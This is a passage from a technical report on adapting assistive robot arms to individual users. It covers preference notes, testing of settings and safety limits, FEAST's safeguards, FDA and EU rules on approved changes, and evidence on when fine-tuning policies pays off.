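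Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, organize such a profile more strictly. In their system, POLAR, every statement contains a single fact about one object, and dated links connect it to that object and to earlier searches for it. The robot has to find the right object in a simulated home. With GPT-5 as the model, it succeeded this often:

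| Situation | No history | Raw history | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier conversation identifies the object | 8.3% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Two or three conversations are needed | 6.3% | 18.4% | 20.6% |
| Similar objects stand nearby | 25.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| The preference has changed | 4.6% | 7.7% | 13.5% |

With GPT-5, the structure made almost no difference when one conversation was enough. It helped more when the robot had to tell similar objects apart or recognize that an old statement no longer applied. The success rates are far too low for a robot that someone depends on, but they also include navigation errors, so they understate how often the robot identified the right object.

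### Asking before, correcting after

Missing notes and wrong notes need different remedies. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested both remedies in a system called PAHF. The robot asks a question when a request is unclear and its notes don't help. If it does the wrong thing, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the user's reply contains a preference and, if so, condenses it into a note. If a similar note exists, the model rewrites that one. Otherwise, the software adds a new one.

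The team simulated 40 users with unusual preferences and later reversed these preferences. The robot chose among written options and, in the tests, could rely only on its notes:

| How the robot learned | Success with the first preferences | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

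After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than one without notes. Its old notes made every request seem clear, so it stopped asking. Corrections solved this, but a robot that learns only from corrections has to make mistakes first.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of mistakes when the robot does both:

mistakes ≤ K + γ·T·m^(−k)

T is the number of requests, γ the share that is unclear, K the number of times the preferences change, and k the number of questions the robot asks per unclear request. Each answer must cut the chance of a wrong choice to at most 1/m of what it was. With 300 requests, 20% of them unclear, two preference changes and m = 4, the robot makes at most 2 + 60/4 = 17 mistakes if it asks one question per unclear request, and at most about 6 if it asks two.

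The proof assumes that answers are always true and that one correction reveals the right action. The team acknowledges that PAHF cannot handle mistaken feedback. The limit also counts every mistake equally. The robot should therefore learn by correction only where mistakes are harmless, as with drinks, and ask before it tries anything new close to the body.

### Preferences nobody stated

Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, infer preferences from what people do. The robot watches which tasks a user does alone and which ones they ask it to do. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and grip strength, and a simple statistical model learns which demands lead this user to ask for help. When the user makes a vague request, the robot scores possible tasks by

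score = relevance × preference

Suppose moving a basket has a relevance of 0.9, but the robot estimates only a 0.3 chance that the user wants help with it. Picking up a sock has a relevance of 0.6 and an estimated 0.8 chance that the user wants help. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.27 for the basket and 0.48 for the sock, so the robot asks whether it should pick up the sock.

The home tests used recorded videos that ended with the request "help me with the laundry". In three situations with ten trials each, at least one of the top two suggestions fitted the user's pattern and helped with the washing in 9, 10 and 10 trials. The robot took about a minute to produce the suggestions. A faster version took 20 to 24 seconds and succeeded in 8, 10 and 7 trials. Both delays are long for someone waiting for help.

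People do not always do what they prefer. Someone may lift a cup alone because their therapist recommended it, or because the robot is slow. Users who can do very little alone also give the robot few examples of tasks they want to keep doing themselves. PARAssist guards against wrong guesses by letting the user choose, and a robot should likewise ask the user before it saves a guess as a note.

Only two of these systems acted on a learned preference with a real robot:

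| System | Tested on | Real robot acted on a preference? |
|---|---|---|
| TidyBot (Wu and colleagues) | Written scenarios and a robot in a test room | Yes, with 240 objects |
| Decision trees (Shankar and colleagues) | Videos shown to ten people with paralysis | No |
| MEMENTO (Kwon and colleagues) | Simulated homes | No |
| POLAR (Lee and colleagues) | Simulated homes, navigation only | No |
| PAHF (Liang and colleagues) | Written choices with simulated users | No |
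| PARAssist (Aliasghari and Nejat) | Home videos and a staged reception desk | Yes, with team members playing all the roles |

None of the experiments tested a note that changes how an arm moves close to a person.

### What to store with the sentence

The failures in these studies suggest seven rules for a note that a robot can use safely. Here they are for the example note, with one error that each prevents:

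| Rule | Entry for the example note | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This user, all tools, approaches from the left | The arm also slows down when it clears the table |
| Date | March 3, 12:40 | The note overrules a newer one about the same approach |
| Source | The user, by voice | A visitor's "hurry up" counts as the user's wish |
| Conflict order | The lower speed wins | "Faster at breakfast" cancels the note at breakfast |
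| Read-back | "From your left, the side by the window: low speed" | The robot uses its own left |
| Expiry | Ask again after three months | The arm stays slow long after a sore shoulder has healed |
| Deletion | Remove the sentence and the rule | The user deletes the sentence, but the arm stays slow |

The scope should name every tool and situation the note applies to. Without this, FEAST also applied a request about sips to the fork and the wiper. Scope also settles many apparent conflicts. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot with a note that a user likes Coke brings her one when she is sleepy, but she prefers tea then. Both notes are correct if the robot gives priority to the more specific one.

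"Faster at breakfast" and "slower from my left" are harder to reconcile, because neither is more specific than the other. If the newer note always took priority, the arm could come quickly from the left at breakfast even though nobody had asked for that. For speed, force and distance from the body, the robot should use the more cautious value and tell the user about the conflict. If the user wants a fast approach from the left at breakfast, the software can store that as a separate note. A newer note with the same scope can replace the old one. What the user said should take priority over what a caregiver said or the robot inferred, except that anyone may ask the arm to slow down or stop.

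The robot should generate the read-back from the compiled rule, using a fixed template. If a language model writes the read-back from the user's original sentence instead, it may match what the user said even when the compiled rule does not. Landmarks such as the window make it easier to notice when left and right are swapped. A trial run without food, as in the JACO system, would also help.

A note's expiry should never make the robot less careful without warning. A note that permits a faster approach can lapse by itself, since the arm then returns to a slower default, but a note that restricts the arm should stay in force until the user answers the question about it. The right expiry period depends on how often the situation occurs. PARAssist learns from the last seven days, which is enough for daily chores but too short for a weekly bath.

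When a user deletes a note, the software must also delete everything it derived from that note, including compiled rules and summaries. If a TidyBot-style summary covers five examples and the user deletes one, the software should write a new summary from the other four. Notes can also reveal a person's illness and daily routine. Kwon and colleagues recommend processing such memories on the robot itself, keeping as little as possible and asking for consent. Engineers may still need to find out why the arm moved as it did on a certain day, but a log of the speeds it used is enough for that, without the user's words.

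## Testing the permitted range and having changes approved

A user may lower the arm's speed at breakfast and record a new wiping movement in the evening, while engineers test the robot only occasionally. With fixed weights, the network's test results remain valid as long as its inputs resemble those in the tests. Engineers still have to test the settings and build limits that work for any input. In some cases, the manufacturer also needs advance approval for the changes.

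### What fixed weights save

Suppose a full test of a feeding arm takes 5,000 trials and the manufacturer has 200 users. With one fixed network, engineers run the 5,000 trials once. If they fine-tune the network for each user, testing all 200 networks as thoroughly takes a million trials. They could run fewer only if they could show that some results carry over from one network to another.

Keeping the network's weights fixed does not reduce the testing needed for the software around it. During a meal with FEAST, Howe wanted to turn off the confirmation pages. The log kept by Jenamani and colleagues contains the request "Top show continue confirmation pages on the web interface", probably a speech recognizer's mistranscription of "Stop showing". The software turned the pages on. The request passed the range check because both values of this setting are permitted. Howe only had to repeat himself,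 but turning the pages off by mistake would have removed a chance to stop the arm.

### Counting the combinations

FEAST's published settings for picking up a bite include three speeds, 96 waiting times (every whole second from 5 to 100), and two confirmation modes. Trying each of the 3 × 96 × 2 = 576 combinations once, at two minutes per trial, takes about 19 hours. Ten settings with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which would take about 82 days of nonstop testing at the same rate.

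Engineers can test fewer combinations if they know how the robot works. The waiting time does not change the arm's path, so they can test it at only 5, 10 and 100 seconds and check that the software rejects 4 and 101. With three speeds and two confirmation modes, 18 combinations remain. They should also time how long the robot actually waits, to catch bugs like the one in Whitneck's timer.

Testing only the ends of each range is enough when danger consistently rises or consistently falls as the setting increases. If an arm is always riskier when it moves faster, is stiffer or stops closer to the face, engineers can test the worst case by combining the highest speed and stiffness with the shortest distance. If they don't know which end of each range is more dangerous, they have to test every combination of the ends, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests for ten settings. An arm that vibrates only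 at medium speed would still pass all of these tests.

A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of values of any two settings occurs at least once. It relies on the idea that most faults depend on only one or two settings. For four settings with three values each, nine tests are enough:

| Test | Speed | Stopping distance | Stiffness | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Far | Low | Short |
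| 2 | Low | Middle | Medium | Long |
| 3 | Low | Near | High | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | Far | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | Medium | Middle | High | Short |
| 6 | Medium | Near | Low | Long |
| 7 | High | Far | High | Long |
| 8 | High | Middle | Low | Medium |
| 9 | High | Near | Medium | Short |

All combinations would take 81 tests. Fewer than nine is impossible, because speed and distance alone have nine pairs.

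The same table also covers ten settings if it is used twice, with each setting assigned its own square in a four-by-four grid. In the first round of nine tests, each setting takes its values from the table column that matches its grid column. In the second round of nine, it uses the table column that matches its grid row. Any two settings differ in their grid row or column, so at least one round contains all nine combinations of their values. Test 1 is the same in both rounds, which leaves 17 different tests.

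A covering array can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings have particular values. Suppose the fork touches the lip only at the near distance, and presses too hard only if the arm is also fast and stiff. The table includes fast and near (test 9), fast and stiff (test 7), and near and stiff (test 3), but no test combines all three. When engineers can foresee such a danger, they should add the combination by hand. Covering every combination of values for any three settings takes at least 27 tests.

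| Method | Tests for ten settings with three values | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one setting at a time from the default | 21 | A fault that needs two changes |
| Pairwise covering array | 17 | A fault that needs three particular values |
| All combinations of the two ends | 1,024 | A fault at a middle value |
| All combinations | 59,049 | A fault between the tested values |

### What 300 trials without a failure show

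One trial per combination reveals only faults that occur nearly every time. If the robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%. A person who takes 25 bites at each of three daily meals takes 525 bites a week, so a failure rate of 1% would mean about five failed approaches a week. Engineers would need about 82,000 trials without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the robot fails less than once a year. Trials can show that a robot is useful, but they are a poor way to show that serious injuries are rare enough. Engineers need limits on force, speed and position for that.

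The bound applies only to the conditions in the trials. If engineers draw the settings at random, in proportion to how often people use them, it applies to the average failure rate over that use. A combination that occurs in one bite out of 200 could then fail every time without breaking the bound, because it adds only 0.5 percentage points to the average. There is also a 22% chance that 300 random trials never include it. Getting the 1% bound for each of the 17 tests in the covering array takes 17 × 300 = 5,100 trials without a failure.

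Trials with the same person are not independent either, since someone who sits unusually low may cause the same failure at every bite. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's trials are. With ten people, 30 bites each and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 4%. Adding people would therefore improve the evidence more than adding bites per person.

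### Limits for inputs that nobody can list

Notes and demonstrations have too many combinations even for a covering array. A store of 400 recordings contains about a billion sets of four, and the network's response to each set also depends on the scene. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word notes. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could test.

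Limiting the policy's output is more practical. Ordinary code can compare each planned movement with the tested limits on position and speed, whatever note or recording led to it. A force sensor can stop the arm if it presses too hard. These checks depend on a few numbers, so engineers can test them thoroughly by sending commands just below and just above each limit, commands with missing values, and commands while a sensor is disconnected. Soft guidance such as RAG-Diff's force penalty cannot replace these checks.

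A robot can hand over the wrong medicine while staying within every limit on speed, position and force, because those limits only cover how it moves. Tasks like handing over medicine also need a check on the action itself, such as the label check.

### The safeguards in FEAST

FEAST has several safeguards that work while the arm is moving. The last column gives failures that each could miss, judging from how it works:

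| Safeguard | How it works | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected zones | The software accepts a plate, drink or head only where it expects one; otherwise the robot goes into a safe state | A wrong position inside the zone |
| Collision monitoring | The software compares the measured joint torques with those a model predicts | Contact too light to stand out from the model's errors |
| Compliant control | The arm gives way when the user pushes it | A user who cannot push |
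| Breakaway fork | The holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force | Painful force below the breaking point |
| Stop buttons | The user has one and an experimenter has another | A user who cannot press in time |
| Watchdog | A program checks that the sensors and stop buttons work | A working sensor with a wrong reading |

A caregiver may stand behind the user during a meal, and without a zone the robot might easily mistake the caregiver's face for the user's. The zones prevent this only if somebody enters them correctly before the meal.

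The breakaway fork matters when the robot places food inside the mouth, because stopping the arm does not free someone who cannot move their head back. If the holder snaps, the person is no longer attached to the robot, but the tip of the fork stays in their mouth and a caregiver may have to remove it. When the fork stops outside the mouth, the team allows only a soft silicone fork. The fork is therefore part of the test conditions, and force tests with a silicone fork do not cover a metal one.

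Jenamani and colleagues are inconsistent about when the arm is compliant. In their main text, they describe compliant control for transfers inside the mouth and collision monitoring at other times, but in their safety appendix they assume that the arm is compliant during every transfer and while wiping. The difference matters to a user like Whitneck, who leans toward a fork that has stopped outside the mouth. By default, the robot measures the head's position only once before it approaches, so tests should include people who lean forward too early.

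When the study ends, there will also be no experimenter in the home to press the second stop button. A caregiver could hold it, but then the robot's safety case would require a caregiver to be present at meals. If the user will eat without a caregiver, engineers have to test whether the user's own button and the automatic safeguards are enough.

### Safety filters and their assumptions

A safety filter is a program between the learned policy and the motors that changes unsafe commands as little as possible. At every control step, it solves

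minimize |u − u_policy|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

Here u_policy is the command from the policy, u is the command sent to the motors, and x describes the arm and its surroundings. The safety margin h is positive in the safe region, as in Shaw and colleagues' method for motion primitives. If the arm starts with a positive margin h(0) and the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so the margin stays positive. This is a simple example of formal verification, which proves that a property holds in every case within stated assumptions. Because the proof covers the filter, it holds for any network, note or recording.

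It also depends on how people move. Let h be the distance d between fork and face, and suppose the head may move toward the fork at up to v_h. The fork's own speed v toward the face must then satisfy

v + v_h ≤ γ·d

With γ = 2 per second and v_h = 0.10 m/s, the fork may approach at 0.30 m/s from 20 cm away and at 0.10 m/s from 10 cm. At 5 cm it has to stop, and any closer it has to back away. Someone like Howe could not eat with this filter, because the fork would never reach their mouth. For the last few centimeters, engineers need a different rule that limits force instead of distance, and the proof about distance no longer applies there.

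Measurement errors reduce the permitted speed further. If the camera may be wrong by 1 cm and its image is 0.1 seconds old, a head moving at up to 0.10 m/s may be 2 cm closer than it appears. At a measured distance of 10 cm, the highest permitted speed then falls from 0.10 to 2 × 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.06 m/s. The guarantee fails if someone coughs and their head moves faster than 0.10 m/s.

The controllers with built-in limits proposed for robot arms in 2025 and 2026 have similar gaps. The motors may lack the torque to follow a safe speed command, and the fork can still touch an eye when every joint is within its limits. A filter used near a person therefore needs trials of the camera and motors as well as a proof.

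Engineers can often check every case in the software that handles settings. A computer can run all 576 of FEAST's combinations through a model of the behavior tree without moving the arm. It could confirm, for example, that no combination lets a transfer start while the stop button is pressed. This result holds only if the model matches the program on the robot.

### Logs, rollback and updates

FEAST records its current behavior trees and logs the steps it has run, what its sensors detected and the results of its safety checks. A language model uses these records to answer the user's questions. Engineers who investigate an incident also need to know which software was running. For each change, the log should contain the time, the old and new values, who asked for it, and the versions of the software and the language model. It should also include a fingerprint of the network, so engineers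 can confirm that the network is still the one they tested. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if any weight does.

A rollback should restore a whole tested configuration, because restoring only yesterday's speed could mix it with today's stiffness, an untested combination. The arm should move away from the user before the rollback starts. The software should keep any restrictions the user has added since and not bring back notes the user has deleted.

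Updates can change behavior even if the weights stay the same. For instance, a new version of the library that resizes camera images may give the network slightly different inputs, and a company that runs a language model on its own servers may replace it. After an update, engineers can work through four steps:

1. Replay recorded camera images and joint states through the old and new software, using the same random noise. Tiny rounding differences are normal, but larger differences in the resulting movements need an explanation.
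2. Repeat the tests of every limit and safeguard, because a fault there can affect all tasks.
3. Rerun old requests and compare the changes with what the user wanted. Jenamani and colleagues list 29 requests from the home meals and 13 from the therapist, which would make a useful test set. One of them, "Feed me As fast as you can", sped up drinks and wiping but not the fork.
4. Repeat trials on the real arm for every task the update could affect.

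A language model can respond differently to the same request, so each request needs to be tested several times. If a model misreads a request 5% of the time, ten runs have only a 40% chance of revealing the problem, while 60 runs have a 95% chance. These runs are easy to repeat because they need no robot arm or volunteer.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The rules that apply depend largely on whether the robot is a medical device, which depends on what the manufacturer intends it for. The EU definition, for instance, includes products intended to alleviate or compensate for a disability, and a feeding arm fits that description well. An identical arm sold to fetch cups for anybody may not be a medical device.

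In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes along with the device, in a request called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on such plans for software functions that use AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

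Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a change covered by the plan needs no new marketing application, while some other changes do. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

Choosing a speed that was already available to users when the FDA cleared the device is ordinary use and needs no predetermined change control plan. Raising the maximum speed changes the device. If the code that controls speed doesn't use AI, the guidance for AI functions may not cover that change. King & Spalding's *FDA publishes final predetermined change control plan guidance* mentions a separate draft from August 2024 that extends such plans to devices without AI.

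A plan is most clearly suited to new weights. A manufacturer could describe how it will fine-tune the network and which tests each new version must pass. Stored demonstrations are harder to classify, because a recording can change the robot's movements without changing its software or weights. The safest course is to describe in the plan who may add recordings, how the software checks them and which limits apply to the resulting movement.

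A plan has to be part of a marketing submission, so a company cannot use this route if the FDA exempts its type of device from such submissions. The company has to find out how the FDA classifies its arm before relying on a plan.

### What the EU's AI Act counts as a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

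Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. Under the amendment, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, but medical devices remain in scope. The high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, if the device needs an assessment by an outside body.

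The manufacturer of a medical feeding arm can include a range of speeds in the original assessment, so that a new speed within that range counts as a planned change. New weights qualify only if the manufacturer planned them and documented their effect on performance. Otherwise, they need a new assessment if they affect compliance. It is unclear whether a robot with fixed weights and a growing store of demonstrations "continues to learn". This may matter little in practice, because any change the manufacturer planned in the original assessment is by definition not a substantial modification.

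Fixed weights may have another legal advantage. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the rules apply can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as its design does not change significantly. The law does not specify whether new weights alone count as a significant change, so a company that fine-tunes an older model after August 2028 risks having to meet the full requirements.

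### The EU's rules for machinery

In the EU, a robot that is not a medical device will usually fall under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from January 2027. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage rules, so the manufacturer of a kitchen robot first has to check which law covers the robot.

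The regulation requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The control system must prevent both the machine and its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. These requirements closely match bounded adaptation. A new speed within a well-tested range is acceptable, but a user must not be able to raise a force limit to a dangerous value. The machine must also record changes to its software and configuration, and the log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years.

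Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function.

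However, the regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A network that continues to train in the home almost certainly qualifies. A network with fixed weights probably does not, but it could be classified either way if its behavior changes as users add demonstrations. Manufacturers can reduce the uncertainty by keeping stop functions and force limits in ordinary code, so that machine learning does not perform the safety function even if the rest of the robot counts as self-evolving.

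The regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. The change must be one the manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. New weights could make an arm more dangerous without meeting that last condition, for instance if existing safeguards can still contain the risk. They would then not be a substantial modification, but the ban on hazardous changes to settings and rules might still apply.

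EU law requires the European Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by August 2, 2028, and reflect AI Act provisions such as those on risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. The required provisions do not include the article with the exception for changes determined in advance, so machinery manufacturers cannot assume they will get the same exception.

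Technical standards are also incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the final text, advised that manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonized standards are available. The manufacturer of a learned arm therefore has to justify its own test plan, including how many trials it runs and which combinations it leaves out.

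### The current safety standard for care robots

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers robots that touch people but excludes medical devices. It therefore does not apply to a feeding arm sold as a medical device, although the standard's list of hazards may still be useful.

The standard was still current in June 2026, but its second edition was awaiting final approval. The final draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics*, covers service robots in general and is also not for medical applications. Companies starting a test program now should compare both editions.

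According to the 2014 edition, no complete, internationally recognized data on pain and injury limits existed when ISO published it. Engineers who choose a force limit for the mouth or an injured arm therefore need their own evidence. Jenamani and colleagues checked FEAST against each clause of the standard and concluded that it complies. They evaluated their own system and relied partly on the robot arm's user guide. They also cite a clause that requires the risk assessment to set limits, such as the highest contact force, "over the entire operational range". The existing risk assessment covers a new speed within the tested range, but engineers must revise it if they raise the maximum.

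For the three kinds of change, the rules lead to these results. Entries marked "probably" are interpretations on which the law is not settled.

| Rules | New speed value | New stored demonstration | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan, for medical devices with a marketing submission | Ordinary use within the cleared range; a higher maximum may need a plan or a new submission | Probably best to cover it in the plan | Covered if the plan describes them; otherwise they may need a new submission |
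| EU AI Act, for medical devices that need outside assessment, from August 2028 | No new assessment if the original one covers the range | Probably the same, if the original assessment covers the store | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Acceptable if it cannot create a hazard; the robot records it | Probably the same, with possible extra duties for self-evolving behavior | Substantial only if unplanned, riskier and in need of the listed protective measures |
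| ISO 13482, for care robots that are not medical devices | The risk assessment must cover the whole range | The risk assessment must cover wrong decisions by the robot | Engineers need to review the risk assessment |

A caregiver who records a demonstration at home is unlikely to know any of these rules, so the manufacturer has to decide before delivery which recordings the robot accepts and what it may do with them. If the software stores a recording only after the resulting movement has stayed within the limits in a trial without food or contact, the manufacturer can describe that procedure once in its assessment and does not have to seek approval for each recording.

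## Deciding when retraining is worth its costs

Some failures persist no matter what the user sets, records or writes down. Engineers can then fine-tune the policy on data from the home, but they must test the new weights, and the training can damage skills that worked before. They should therefore first check whether the robot needs new weights.

Bounded adaptation can do little when the base policy lacks a movement. If the policy has never learned to twist a lid, no speed setting will make it twist one, and retrieved demonstrations have so far been an unreliable way to teach new movements. Settings and notes also can't correct a perception error that occurs in one home, such as a shiny handle that the depth camera places 3 cm too far away. Some contact skills can't be reduced to a setting because they consist of reacting to what the arm feels. Someone who frees a jammed lid, for example,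 presses, turns, notices a slip and changes grip. Of the ten requests that FEAST does not cover, five need new skills or equipment.

### Finding the cause of a repeated failure

The procedure in this table is a proposal. Engineers can work through it from top to bottom and stop at the first test that succeeds.

| Cause | Test | Cheapest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing memory | The task works once somebody tells the robot where the object is or which one the user means | Store the location or a note |
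| Poor perception | The task works once an engineer enters the object's true position | Change the lighting or mark the object; retrain only the detector if that fails |
| Wrong value | The task works at another permitted value | Change the value |
| Missing setting | The task works when an engineer changes a quantity that users cannot reach | Offer that quantity as a setting, with a tested range |
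| Missing skill | Nothing above works, but a person steering the same arm succeeds | Change the object or the task, then try a hand-written movement or stored demonstrations, and fine-tune last |

Memory and perception come first because changing the speed won't help a robot that reaches beside the handle. The last test, whether a skilled operator can do the task with the same arm, cameras and force limits, can prevent a lot of wasted training. If the operator can't do it, retraining is unlikely to help.

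A network that turns images directly into movement has no stored handle position for an engineer to correct. Engineers can instead change what the camera sees, for example by covering the handle with matte tape. They should also repeat each test, because the result can vary from run to run.

Suppose a robot fails to open a kitchen drawer in 17 of 20 attempts (all numbers in this example are illustrative). In six of those failures, the gripper closes beside the steel handle, always when the sun is shining on it. Entering the handle's true position solves this, so the cause is poor perception, and a strip of matte tape on the handle is enough to fix it.

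In the other 11 attempts, the gripper held the handle but the drawer stuck. A spring scale shows that it takes 18 newtons to free the drawer and 6 newtons to slide it. The robot's pulling force has a permitted range of 5 to 15 newtons, so no permitted setting can reliably free the drawer. An engineer raises the force to 20 newtons, and the drawer opens.

A higher force creates a new danger, even though the problem looks like a range that is too narrow. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter, a yielding arm pulls with 18 newtons when its target is 9 cm beyond the gripper. Once the drawer comes free, moving it takes only 6 newtons, which corresponds to a distance of 3 cm, so the gripper jumps at least 6 cm toward a person sitting in front of the drawer. At 600 newtons per meter, the jump shrinks to about 2 cm, but a stiffer arm also presses harder on anything it hits by accident.

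The caregiver opens the same drawer with 8 newtons of force by rocking the handle from side to side, and can also do this while steering the robot arm. The policy never rocks the handle in 20 attempts, so it either lacks this skill or uses it too rarely to help.

The cheapest remedy is still to rub candle wax on the drawer's runners. If the drawer then opens with 7 newtons, the robot can use its default force. Teaching the robot to rock drawers makes sense only if nobody can repair this drawer, or if drawers stick in many users' homes.

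### How many demonstrations fine-tuning needs

The answer depends strongly on the base model. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six robot models on simulated tabletop tasks. One set contained ten tasks that differed in how the objects were arranged. After training on all 432 demonstrations, five of the models succeeded in 97% to 99% of trials. With fewer demonstrations, the same five were far apart:

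| Model | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 94% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 73.0% |
| π0 | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 60.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 30.8% |

GR00T is Nvidia's family of robot models. The demonstrations cover all ten tasks, so 50 demonstrations means about five per task. The newer GR00T models needed more data than N1.5 here, although their developers report that the newer models do better without fine-tuning. A manufacturer that expects to fine-tune models for individual homes should therefore measure how fast a model learns from a few demonstrations, because its performance without fine-tuning does not predict this.

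These results are optimistic for a home because Chand and Villa Floran saved several versions during each training run, tested each in 400 simulated trials and reported the best. Running that many trials of each version in a person's home would be impractical.

Real robots have needed much more data. In *Any2Act* (2026), π0.5 averaged only 19.2% and GR00T N1.7 averaged 23.5% after training on 20 demonstrations per task, so the main comparison used 50 per task for both models. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) trained several policies on 500 demonstrations recorded in the test setting. Fine-tuned models generally beat policies trained from scratch, but success was lower for stacking blocks than for moving bread or towels.

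*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an update for one home. The team fine-tuned a version of π0 for a seven-jointed Franka arm, using about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or 100 of putting a plate in a dish rack, with each set recorded in a single place. In that place, the robot did much better than before fine-tuning, with a success rate of 70% to 80%. With other objects, backgrounds or camera angles, the usual fine-tuning methods averaged only 30% to 50%.

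The percentages include partial credit, such as 20% for picking up the eraser, and each comes from ten trials. Even so, the drop is a concern for assistive robots, because a camera on a wheelchair sees the kitchen from a different angle each time the user parks, even if the kitchen itself stays the same for years. Whoever records the demonstrations should therefore move the chair, change the lighting and swap the objects between recordings, since the robot will probably learn more from 50 varied recordings than from 50 nearly identical ones.

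### Fine-tuning compared with leaving the weights alone

Only a few experiments compare retraining with the alternatives on the same robot. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a vision-language model controlled an arm without task demonstrations and averaged 79.4% across six tasks. One of the competing models, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task in the same workspace, averaged 96.7%.

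Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the two hardest tasks, which the average does not show. On the other four, the model already succeeded in at least 90% of trials without demonstrations. On the hardest task, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 33.3% to 80.0%. At 50 demonstrations per task, the two hardest tasks accounted for only 100 of the 300 demonstrations. It would therefore make sense to fine-tune for the tasks the unchanged model often fails and use the unchanged model for the rest.

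*Any2Act*, by contrast, takes a demonstration as part of its input. With only 20 demonstrations per task, it beat a GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned on 50 per task by 25.2 percentage points in 600 real trials of new skills. The advantage was largest for gathering, sorting and pouring, where the demonstration shows the order of the steps and how the two arms work together. But the developers had also adapted *Any2Act* with those 20 demonstrations, so the trials probably did not test frozen weights. *RICL* compared prompting with fine-tuning more directly, using the same demonstrations for both, and fine-tuning did better.

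These results suggest trying retrieval first when the robot knows the steps of a task but puts them in the wrong order. Fine-tuning is more likely to work when the task requires a movement the robot has never made.

### What the robot forgets

The most alarming figure on forgetting comes from a much larger change than a home update. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary vision-language model on robot recordings to turn it into a robot policy. Its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if certain objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in one ordinary picture question for every robot example did not prevent the drop.

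Guessing would normally score far higher than 0.04%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. It may still have been able to interpret images. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, found that π0.5 answered 8.2% of general picture questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for the vision-language model it was built from. Yet it completed 88% to 96% of the tasks in three simulated robot test sets. The loss matters if engineers want the same network to answer the user's questions, but it is weak evidence about whether the robot can still pick up a cup.

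An update for one home starts from a finished robot policy, so the relevant question is whether the robot loses movements. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught π0.5 five tasks one after another on a real arm, with 500 demonstrations each. They then tested all five. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit:

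| Task, in training order | Trained on this task alone | After all five tasks | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
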